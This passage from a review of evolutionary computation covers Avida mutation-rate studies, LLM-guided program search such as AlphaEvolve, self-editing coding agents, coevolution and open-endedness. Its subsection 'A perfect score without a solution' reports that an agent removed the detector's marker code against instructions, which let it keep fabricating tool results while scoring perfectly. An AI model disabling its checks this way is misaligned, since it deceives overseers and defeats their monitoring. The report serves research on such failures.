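Edmonds and Spector both had to discourage copying. In Avida, organisms can in principle contain code that varies their offspring, but Spector and colleagues note that the organisms generally copy themselves exactly and the system adds the mutations. Where organisms have evolved their own variation methods, nobody has seen these methods contribute significantly to evolution.

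An experiment on a simpler inherited trait, the mutation rate, helps to explain why. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) first evolved Avida populations at 15 fixed rates for about 15,000 generations. Populations with about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation reached the highest final fitness. The researchers then let each organism inherit its own rate, which had a 50% chance of changing in each generation.

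| Mutation rate | Final fitness (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the best value | 14.45 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 10 | 4.61 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 |

In populations that started at a rate of 10, the rate fell past the best value. In those that started at 0.001, it rose for a while but stayed below a hundredth of the best value.

Clune and colleagues also tested organisms with the best mutation rate against otherwise identical ones that did not mutate. The non-mutating organisms won all 50 contests, each in fewer than 40 generations. If half of all mutations were harmless, for example, only about 10% of offspring would escape harm at 4.6 mutations per genome. A lineage without mutations avoids this harm immediately, but misses improvements that might appear hundreds of generations later.

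To find out whether fitness valleys caused the problem, Clune and colleagues built a simple environment in which fitness depended only on how many copies of one instruction an organism had. The best number of copies differed between two alternating seasons. With no valley, or only a narrow one, populations evolved mutation rates close to the best value and did slightly better than populations whose rate was fixed at that value. Wider valleys required higher mutation rates, but populations evolved rates below what was needed.

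The long wait for a useful mutation was part of the reason. In one set of 250 contests across a wide valley, a lineage with the best mutation rate, here 0.24, competed with one whose rate was a quarter as high. The low-rate lineage took over in 24 of them. It never took over when one member of the other lineage started on the far side of the valley. Low rates also reinforce themselves, because they lengthen the wait for the next useful mutation, which gives even lower rates more time to spread.

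### When change favours variation

A changing environment can make variation useful sooner. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes simulations by Earl and Deem in which proteins could change by single mutations or by swapping larger pieces. The rates of both could evolve. When the environment changed faster or more drastically, selection favoured the larger changes.

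But mutation rates can evolve to be too low even in a changing environment, as they did when Clune and colleagues periodically switched the functions that Avida rewarded. A likely reason is that useful mutations remained too rare to offset the harmful ones.

Selection can also improve the effects of mutations without increasing their number, as it did when Kumawat and colleagues alternated between environments. Each time a familiar environment returned, lineages that could readapt quickly had an advantage. This is selection for evolvability, but it depends on future environments resembling past ones.

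### Does the improvement compound?

Inherited methods of variation can improve a search if useful offspring appear before lineages that copy themselves more safely take over. This is easiest when improvements are a few small steps away or when the environment often requires changes that the population can make. Otherwise, selection favours copying unless the designers penalise it, as Spector and Moscovici did with entropy. Such a penalty ensures that programs keep varying their offspring but doesn't guarantee that the variations become more useful.

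For the improvement to compound, better procedures would also have to speed up the discovery of still better ones. Edmonds's system could not do this fully, because a fixed set of ten hand-designed operators made all the changes to the evolving operators. AutoDoG could in principle, because the code that makes a child also makes the child's reproductive code.

A direct test would take reproductive procedures from several points in a run, use each to start a new search on the same unfamiliar problem, and see whether later procedures improved both programs and procedures faster. None of these experiments ran such a test. Spector and colleagues showed that ways of reproducing changed during a run, and the 2017 results suggest that evolved procedures can sometimes rival human designs. Neither result shows that improvement accelerated. Hand-designed variation has also remained hard to beat, and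 *Effective Adaptive Mutation Rates for Program Synthesis* (2024) reports that UMAD has produced some of the best results on software synthesis benchmarks.

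## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

Evolved variation operators have rarely beaten human-designed ones. Since about 2022, researchers have instead used language models trained on human-written code to mutate programs. The rest can stay much as it was in genetic programming, with a population of programs, a score and selection.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the problem is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A simple first program might arrange 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a grid and fit one of radius 0.041 into a gap, which scores 2.541. The system then repeats these steps:

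1. It stores every surviving program with its score.
2. It chooses a parent, usually one with a high score, and often a few other programs as examples.
3. It sends their code and scores to a language model, along with a description of the problem, and asks for a better version.
4. It runs the new program within a time limit. An evaluator, which is ordinary code supplied by the user, checks that the circles fit and adds up the radii.
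5. It keeps the new program if it earns a place in the store.

Systems differ in how they choose which programs to keep. OpenEvolve, an open-source system, groups programs by features such as complexity and keeps the best in each group, so a mediocre program can survive if the better ones are in other groups. It also runs several populations that occasionally exchange programs, as Barricelli's strips did.

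Step 3 is the main difference from Koza's method. In a single edit, a model can replace the grid with a numerical optimizer that moves the circles and adjusts their radii. A blind operator would probably need many changes to get there, and most of the intermediate programs would score no better than the grid or not run. Avida's populations faced the same difficulty when only EQU earned merit.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

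Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced the idea in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), where a language model mutated programs that built simulated walking robots. Google DeepMind then developed FunSearch, which found new solutions to the cap set problem (choosing as many points as possible with no three in a line) and better rules for packing items into bins. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, appeared in 2025. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, compare the two:

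| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function of up to 10–20 lines | a whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to test a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors |
| Programs requested from the model | millions | thousands |
| Effect of using a larger model | no benefit | better results |

AlphaEvolve's developers reported a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires when applied twice. They also reported that a new scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and that faster code for matrix multiplication cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%.

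Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them, beat it on several, and fell short on others. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

They mostly evolved programs that search for a solution instead of stating one. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far. One slow, compute-intensive request to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates that took little compute. The evolved programs were hard to interpret, although mathematicians could still study the solutions they found.

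In another mode, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that worked for a problem of any size. For one problem, it found a general construction, a second AI system proved it correct, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

The choice of model mattered less than one might expect. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many requests as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much, so it was cheaper overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. But runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheaper ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

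AlphaEvolve worked best when the score could rise in small steps, and sometimes struggled when it could not. A language model can make larger jumps than blind mutation can, but it still benefits from a score that rewards partial progress.

### Are the edits better than blind ones?

Many of a model's edits fail. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked a model for seven programs at a time on the circle problem. The first program was valid in only 14.5% of the sets and improved on its parent in 9.1%. At least one of the seven improved on its parent in 32.7% of the sets.

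By comparison, Schulte and colleagues found that about 37% of random edits left ordinary software passing its tests. The model's advantage on the circle problem was that nearly two-thirds of its valid first programs were improvements, even though its edits were large and often broke something. In Ofria and colleagues' Redcode populations, by contrast, no beneficial mutations appeared after the first 70 generations. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

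In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2027) compared language-model and hand-designed mutations for evolving rules for trading futures. They also trained a model to mutate these rules. To make training examples, they took good programs, edited them to make them worse, and reversed the order so that each example showed an improvement.

The training also taught the model to control the size of a mutation, measured by how often the parent and child give different trading signals. If they differ in 200 of 1,000 hours, the size is 0.2. Siper and colleagues could then ask for a "low", "medium" or "high" mutation. The correlation between requested and actual size was 0.82, compared with 0.02 for a model that had learned those words without measured examples.

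The following table gives averages over 36 searches per method. Search progress is the area under the curve of the best score to date, so it is higher when good programs appear early. The other scores are Sharpe ratios, which compare a strategy's return with how much that return varies.

| Source of mutations | Search progress | Score on data used for selection | Score on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
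| Specially trained model | 751 | 1.44 | 0.45 |
| Hand-designed edits to program trees | 570 | 1.19 | 0.35 |
| Same model before special training | −109 | −0.18 | −0.22 |

The model was small, with eight billion parameters, and before its special training it did much worse than the hand-designed edits.

### Letting the model run experiments

In most of these systems, the model can't run anything before it proposes a program. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write and run its own experiments before submitting a program for scoring. The paper measures the effect of the experiments by comparing this system with an otherwise identical one that lacks them.

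One task was to pack items of sizes 20 to 100 into bins of capacity 150 as the items arrive. The starting rule, Best Fit, puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least space. In one run, the model generated 400 test sequences and found that 58% of the waste came from spaces smaller than 20, which no item could fill. It then estimated *U*(*L*), the waste that a bin with *L* units of space would finally have. An item of size *s* changes this expected waste from *U*(*L*) to *U*(*L* − *s*), so the new rule chose the bin with the highest value of

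*U*(*L*) − *U*(*L* − *s*)

For example, suppose *U* is 9 for every space above 20 and equals the space itself below 20. An item of size 50 could go into a bin with 60 units left or one with 100. Best Fit chooses the first bin, which leaves 10 units that nothing can fill, for a value of 9 − 10 = −1. The new rule chooses the second, for a value of 9 − 9 = 0. This was the first rule that the model submitted from that population, and it cut the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins from 6.6% to 5.4%.

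Across three language models, the final excess averaged 3.4–4.5% with experiments and 5.5–6.3% without. Experiments made a run several times as expensive, but at equal cost they still gave better results on this task. On a second task, scheduling jobs in a workshop, the version without experiments led early because its first improvements cost little.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether several systems could recover the equation that had generated a set of data. They ran each system once on each of 12 problems, and counted equations that were exact or had only negligible extra terms:

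| System | How it works | Equations recovered | Cost of language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | evolution with experiments | 11 | $7 |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | evolution only | 6 | $12 |
| SR-Scientist | one agent with data analysis | 6 | $7 |
| LLM-SR | evolution, one request per program | 3 | $111 |
| PySR | genetic programming | 1 | none |

There was only one run per problem, so the difference between LLM-SR and genetic programming is weak evidence that a language model's mutations are better on their own. The stronger result is the gain from experiments, which let the model learn how a program behaves before proposing the next change.

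### Agents that edit their own code

The systems described so far improve programs for some outside task, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves the program that makes the edits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named it partly after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so they test each change on coding problems instead.

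What evolves is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The first agent could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each iteration works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its attempts at the coding problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
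3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, up from 20.0% at the start. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included replacing a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, and choosing the best of several attempts at a problem.

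Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered (the Polyglot scores here are for a subset of 50 tasks):

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

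The third row gives evidence on whether improvement compounds. When the agents could not use their improvements to make further edits, the gain on SWE-bench was 19 percentage points, compared with 30 for the full system. In the full system, 51.3% of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the edits. This is better evidence than the earlier work on evolved operators, because it compares improving editors with a fixed one. It suggests that better agents made better edits, but not that progress accelerated.

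The improvements did not always carry over to other language models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot was tested with two models not used during its evolution, and it raised each model's score by only about one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues interpret both results as evidence of general improvement, but the second could equally mean that evolution mainly corrected one model's weaknesses.

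The language model's weights stayed frozen, and the agents could not alter the benchmarks or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. "Self-improvement" here means better use of a fixed model. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting agents rewrite the model's training too, but leave this to future work because of the computation it would require.

Later systems have changed how the search chooses parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This addresses a problem Edmonds also faced, that an agent's own score may not predict how good its descendants will be. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% and 78.3% for two later self-editing systems on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. These systems used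 different language models, so we can't tell from the scores how much the search itself has improved.

### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues ran a further experiment to stop agents from making up tool results. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote a command and a plausible result as text without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in text the model had written, the result was made up.

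One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model kept faking, but the detector found nothing because the model no longer had any markers to imitate.

The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and found that such cheating was more common when the code was visible. It resembles the behavior of the program in Lehman and colleagues' collection that deleted the files of correct answers. A language model's knowledge of code helps it find useful edits, but can also help it find edits that defeat the measurement.

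### How much does evolution add?

A language model may already be able to write a good program if asked often enough. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests this with two methods. Independent sampling sends the same request many times and keeps the best answer. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran and asks for another batch. This method has inheritance but does not favour high-scoring parents.

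They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method could spend $20 per problem. Four of the results were:

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Triangles among points (Heilbronn) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
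| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |

Higher is better in every row. Over all nine problems, sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five. The model's training data ended before AlphaEvolve appeared, so the model had not memorized AlphaEvolve's answers.

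These results cast doubt on how much elaborate selection adds at this budget. They cast less doubt on inheritance, because sequential sampling, which reuses earlier programs, did better than independent sampling. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of the differences may be due to chance. AlphaEvolve's much better result on the sphere problem probably reflects a larger budget and more expert knowledge, but its search method may also have helped.

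The simple methods did well on other tasks too. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems when each method generated 50 programs. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat a specialised system in six and independent sampling in only two.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the design of an evolutionary system can still matter. At equal cost, their system had the best score in 15 of 16 comparisons with three other evolutionary systems. But these comparisons did not include simple sampling of the kind Gideoni and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues' comparisons also omit the starting agent given several attempts at each problem, although making several attempts was one of the improvements that evolution found.

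### Gains that shrink on new data

A search that tests many programs can also select a program that was lucky rather than better. Suppose 50 agents all have a true success rate of 40%, and each answers 100 questions. Their scores will have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and the best of the 50 will typically score about 51%. That agent will score about 40% on new questions.

Gideoni and colleagues found a similar effect when they evolved procedures for answering questions from a mathematics competition. The selected procedures were more than 10% less accurate on the 2025 questions used for testing than on the 2024 questions used for selection. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer lost only about 5%, and was more accurate on the test than any evolved procedure. The later questions may have been harder, but that would have affected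 both approaches. Retesting the most promising procedures during the search led to a better choice.

In Siper and colleagues' trading experiment, the trained model's average score fell from 1.44 on the data used for selection to 0.45 on later data. Its lead over hand-designed edits fell from 0.24 to 0.10.

Gains can, however, carry over to different kinds of data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The test data differed in kind from the training and validation data, and one of the evolved designs still outperformed the existing probes.

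### Where the guidance enters

Some of the guidance comes from the model's training, which supplies standard algorithms, mathematical facts and programming habits that people worked out. More comes from the person who sets up the search. Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve a prompt with expert hints for the circle problem, such as using circles of different sizes. It reached the best published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in one of three with a minimal prompt.

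How people formulate the problem can matter even more. On one problem where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve and all three $20 methods improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 at the same cost. None of these systems changes its own formulation of the problem.

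Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) show in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* how much design can go into the score. They tried to place as many ones as possible in a grid without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine crossings. Using OpenEvolve, they established the exact maximum for three grid sizes for the first time, for less than $30 each. They also found lower bounds for 41 other grid sizes, but matched only four of the seven known maximums they tried.

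Bhan and colleagues described the problem as a grid because language models reason poorly about graphs, its usual form. Each program produced two grids. The first had to obey the rule, and earned double points for matching the best result so far and quadruple points for beating it. The second could break the rule, but earned more points the less it did so. After noticing that some programs relied too heavily on random search, they also discouraged edits that turned a program into a purely random search.

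## Do parasites and rivals keep evolution inventive?

Evolution can completely solve a fixed problem. Once the Avida lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced could perform all nine rewarded functions, it could only gain by copying itself faster. An opponent that also evolves might keep creating new problems, because any strategy that beats it favours opponents that can withstand that strategy. In this process, called coevolution, each lineage's success depends on others that are also evolving.

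In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. The hypothesis holds that organisms must keep evolving just to maintain their fitness relative to the organisms around them, so it predicts constant change but not necessarily progress.

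### Running in a circle

Suppose there are two types of host, A and B, and two types of parasite. Parasite a can infect only A, and parasite b can infect only B. At first, 90% of hosts are A and 90% of parasites are a. If they meet at random, 82% of meetings lead to infection (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The rare B hosts usually escape, so they multiply and the cycle begins:

| Stage | Hosts | Parasites | Meetings that cause infection | What spreads next |
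|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% A | 90% a | 82% | B hosts |
| 2 | 90% B | 90% a | 18% | b parasites |
| 3 | 90% B | 90% b | 82% | A hosts |
| 4 | 90% A | 90% b | 18% | a parasites |

After stage 4, the populations return to stage 1. Each type that spreads does better against its current opponents than the type it replaces, but nothing new ever appears.

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, distinguish local progress against current opponents, historical progress against earlier opponents, and global progress against all possible opponents. The cycle above has only local progress. The infection rate can also hide progress, because it stays flat if hosts and parasites improve at the same rate.

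In 1979, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described four possible outcomes of an evolutionary arms race: the two sides cycle endlessly, one drives the other extinct, one reaches its best possible form, or both get stuck at a local optimum.

### A parasite that preserved variety

In Tierra, Ray tested whether parasites help different kinds of program to coexist. He put hosts of 20 lengths into one soup, under conditions that favoured short programs, and let the system execute 30 million instructions. Only the eight shortest lengths survived. When he repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's own. Ray compared the parasite to a keystone species, whose presence allows many others to persist.

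Ray had switched mutation off and required programs to copy themselves exactly, so the experiment shows that a parasite can preserve existing variety, not that it leads to anything new. He reported only one run of each kind, and the parasite may only have slowed the loss of variety. When Ray let programs evolve, hyperparasites eventually eliminated the parasites.

### Test cases that evolve

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used parasites to solve a practical problem. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. Three comparisons are enough for three numbers:

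| Comparison | Result, starting from 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|
| Positions 1 and 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Positions 2 and 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Positions 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3 |

The aim is to sort every possible input with as few comparisons as possible. For 16 numbers, the best known network used 65 comparisons in 1962 and 60 by 1969. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort any input, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests are enough to fully check a 16-input network.

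Hillis evolved 65,536 networks on a grid, where each mated with others nearby, and scored them on random samples of test cases. His best network had 65 comparisons. Populations tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, and most of the tests soon became useless because nearly every network passed them.

Hillis then added a population of parasites, each a set of 10 to 20 test cases. A parasite scored a point for each test that the network at its grid location failed. When a flawed type of network became common, tests that exposed its flaw spread. The best network now had 61 comparisons, and he saw no tendency for populations to get stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations.

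This is a real improvement, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from coevolution. Hillis reported his best results without saying how many runs they took. Parasites also reduced the computation needed for testing, which allowed longer runs. He tried changing the tests over time or across the grid without evolving them, but did not report those results in detail. He also supplied the first 32 comparisons, which most of the best known networks share. The populations kept changing but never matched the 60-comparison network that a person found in 1969.

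### Parasites and complex functions

Hillis's parasites helped solve a problem he had set. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Luis Zaman and colleagues (2014) asked whether parasites could make programs more complex when complexity brought no extra reward. Their Avida hosts needed a resource to reproduce and could obtain it by performing any of nine logic functions, with no greater reward for harder ones. A parasite could infect a host if both performed at least one of the same functions, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. All hosts and parasites started with only NOT, one of the two simplest functions.

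EQU, the most complex function, evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. The researchers measured a host's complexity as the minimum number of NAND operations that its hardest function requires, and compared several treatments:

| Parasites | Complexity of hosts |
|---|---|
| None | rose slightly |
| Coevolving with the hosts | highest |
| Removed halfway through | between the two |
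| Kept at the mix found halfway through an earlier run | between the two |
| Changing as in an earlier run, without responding to the hosts | between the two |
| One host and one parasite selected at a time | no different from having no parasites |

Zaman and colleagues explain that the hosts didn't just cycle between two simple functions, like A and B above, because the parasites had a kind of memory. Several types of host existed at once, so parasites evolved to perform four or five functions, including ones that few hosts still used. If the parasites perform the four simplest functions, which need one or two NAND operations each, a host that goes back to NOT is still vulnerable. It can escape only by performing one of the other five functions, which need three to five operations.

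Selecting a single host and parasite at each step removed this memory, and the effect on complexity disappeared. In the treatment with unresponsive parasites, hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 populations, so the lower complexity may partly reflect the absence of parasites and not just their failure to respond.

Coevolution with parasites also made hosts more evolvable, because selection favoured lineages that could escape parasites with a single mutation. The researchers made every possible single-instruction substitution in the most common host genome from each population. Mutations that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. The difference was smaller, but remained, when they compared hosts that performed the same functions.

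Parasites thus replaced the graded rewards that Lenski and colleagues had used, but the designers still supplied the nine functions. Complexity eventually levelled off at about the same point whether hosts began with NOT or EQU. Hosts that began with EQU even became simpler at first, because any function the parasites lacked let them escape. In 12 of the 50 runs with parasites, the parasites died out, nearly always after the hosts had evolved XOR or EQU.

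### Fighting every earlier champion

Core War gives opponents many more ways to differ. Kumar and colleagues first used a language model to evolve programs against 294 fixed opponents written by people, running a separate search for each. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human ones, but each program alone beat or tied only 27.9% on average, so most were specialists that had adapted to one opponent.

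In their main experiment, Digital Red Queen, the target changed between rounds. The first round evolved a program to beat a human-written one, and each later round evolved a new program to beat all the earlier champions. The programs fought in a shared memory, and at every step those still running split a fixed number of points, so a program did best by surviving while eliminating its rivals. The researchers ran this 96 times from different starting programs, then tested the champions against 317 human programs.

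Champions became more general over successive rounds, beating or tying a larger share of the human programs. One particularly strong champion beat or tied about 85% of them. The champions' behaviour, measured by their scores against each human program, also became more alike across the 96 runs. Their code did not, which suggests that different programs arrived at similar strategies. The convergence was weak and visible only in averages over many runs. If the fitted trend continued, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

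Kumar and colleagues counted cycles of three champions in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. They found 77% fewer cycles when each new program had to face up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest one.

But a longer history also brings the problem closer to being fixed, because each new champion changes the objective less than the one before. The newest champion is one of two opponents in the second round and one of ten in the tenth. This partly explains why behaviour changed more slowly within each run, but not why separate runs became more alike.

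Rivalry also did not provide all the variety the search needed. Like OpenEvolve, the system grouped programs within each round, in this case by how much memory they used and how many processes they started. When the researchers put all programs in a single group, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

### How rivalries fail

In *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) describes several ways coevolution can go wrong. Besides cycling, populations can become too specialised, like the Core War programs that evolved against one opponent.

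Disengagement occurs when one side becomes so much better that selection stops working on the other. Suppose every parasite in Hillis's system contained only tests that no current network could pass. A network that sorted half of all possible inputs would score zero, the same as one that sorted none. The networks would then drift at random instead of improving.

One remedy is to make parasites less virulent by giving the highest scores to those that defeat their hosts often but not always. Cartlidge and Seth Bullock introduced this approach in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002). It worked in a simple model, and their results with sorting networks suggested that it could help with practical problems.

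Coevolving rivals can get stuck in a mediocre stable state, where both stop improving even though better strategies exist. For example, two chess programs might keep playing the same drawn game. Neither can escape if a mutant that tries something else usually loses at first. Blair and Pollack's *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?* calls these equilibria collusive and suggests that success may depend more on the task and environment than on the details of the learning algorithm. Mixing cooperation with competition may also help. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Moran and Pollack in which a mixture led to greater growth in complexity.

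The usual remedy for cycling is to test programs against past opponents as well as present ones. Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four methods in simulated robots, where predators evolved to catch prey quickly and prey evolved to avoid them. They ran each method ten times, then tested the best robots from every run against each other. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Method | Opponents used | Predators' score | Prey's score |
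|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | random past champions | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | past champions, with weaker ones removed once the archive is full | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | past champions from ten populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | a varied current population | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The Generalist method trains robots against ten opponents, then tests them against all 80 in the current population and discards changes that help only against the original ten. All four methods produced global progress in the long run, but only the Generalist method did so steadily. Its best robots still had weaknesses. For example, one prey robot moved back and forth in a way that made an otherwise effective predator spin harmlessly on the spot.

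*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes cycling and disengagement to the lack of a stable but improving standard of comparison. An archive of opponents provides stability, but as it grows, each new opponent counts for less. The Generalist method avoids this by using a varied current population instead of an archive. The varied parasites in Avida had a similar effect, because together they could still infect types of host that had become rare.

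### More novelty, but for how long?

These experiments support a limited version of the hypothesis. Rivals can keep a search progressing after a fixed score has stopped helping, and in Avida they produced functions and evolvability that did not appear without them. None of the experiments shows that rivals can do this indefinitely.

A rivalry can stop producing novelty because the designers allow only a few ways to escape. The clearest case is Avida, where a host that performs one function has nine to choose from, and parasites often cover four or five of them. More functions would probably have prolonged the contest, but someone would have had to add them.

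Inventiveness can also run out because one strategy works against almost every opponent. Core War allows a huge number of programs, yet the champions' behaviour still became more alike. Once such a strategy exists, further rivalry mostly refines it. The evidence for this is tentative, because the convergence was weak and the growing history of opponents also slowed change. Nolfi and Pagliuca also leave open whether their robots could keep improving without limit.

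On present evidence, rivalry delays convergence, sometimes for a long time, but has not been shown to prevent it. Rivalry is most productive when opponents remain varied and evenly matched, which in these experiments usually depended on the designers' choices.

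## How would we know that evolution is open-ended?

A rivalry that has lasted for a million generations may stop in the next thousand, so researchers need a way to tell lasting invention from a long delay. They call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new adaptive forms instead of settling, but they disagree about what has to be new. *Open-Ended Evolution* (2022), an entry in an encyclopedia of artificial life, notes that some consider continual novelty sufficient. Channon, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, lists stricter definitions from a series of workshops. The main candidates are:

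- new forms keep appearing, whether or not they are useful
- new adaptations keep appearing, meaning changes that help their bearers survive or reproduce
- organisms, or the interactions between them, keep growing more complex
- new kinds of individual or interaction keep appearing, as when single cells first formed bodies

A system can meet one definition of open-ended evolution, such as continued novelty, but fail another, such as growing complexity. Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* analysed a Tierra run of 6 billion instructions in which processor time was proportional to program length. It sorted the programs into 26 types that behaved differently in contests with each other, and estimated each type's complexity, meaning how many instructions' worth of information it needed. Nine types first appeared after more than 2.4 billion instructions, and programs grew from 80 instructions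 to as many as 526. But those nine types had complexities of only 26 to 44 instructions, compared with 70 for the 80-instruction program present at the start.

### Surprising but learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. The system produces a series of artifacts, which could be organisms, programs or scientific papers. The observer studies the first *t* of them and tries to predict a later one, number *T*, with an expected error of ℓ(*t*, *T*). The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

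- Novelty: however much the observer has seen, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. For every *t* and *T* there is a *T′* > *T* with ℓ(*t*, *T′*) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- Learnability: seeing more of the series always makes later artifacts easier to predict. If *t* < *t′* < *T*, then ℓ(*t′*, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

With invented errors, part of such a series might look like this:

| Artifacts seen | Error on artifact 4 | Error on artifact 5 | Error on artifact 6 |
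|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The prediction errors increase along each row, which is novelty, and decrease down each column, which is learnability. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because once the observer has learned how the static is distributed, later pictures are no harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

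Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues point out that a perfect Go player would find nothing new in AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, while an average player would at some point stop learning from it. They consider this acceptable because the claim becomes testable once someone specifies the observer. The novelty condition has a weakness, though, because it doesn't say how much harder prediction must become. If the observer's prediction errors are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, they keep rising without ever reaching 1, and the system can still qualify even though the increases become negligible.

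### Counting what survives

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard's evolutionary activity statistics need only a record of which components existed at each time. A component can be a gene, a whole genotype, a species or a family of species. Bedau and Packard reasoned that useful innovations tend to persist, so they gave each component a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which it exists.

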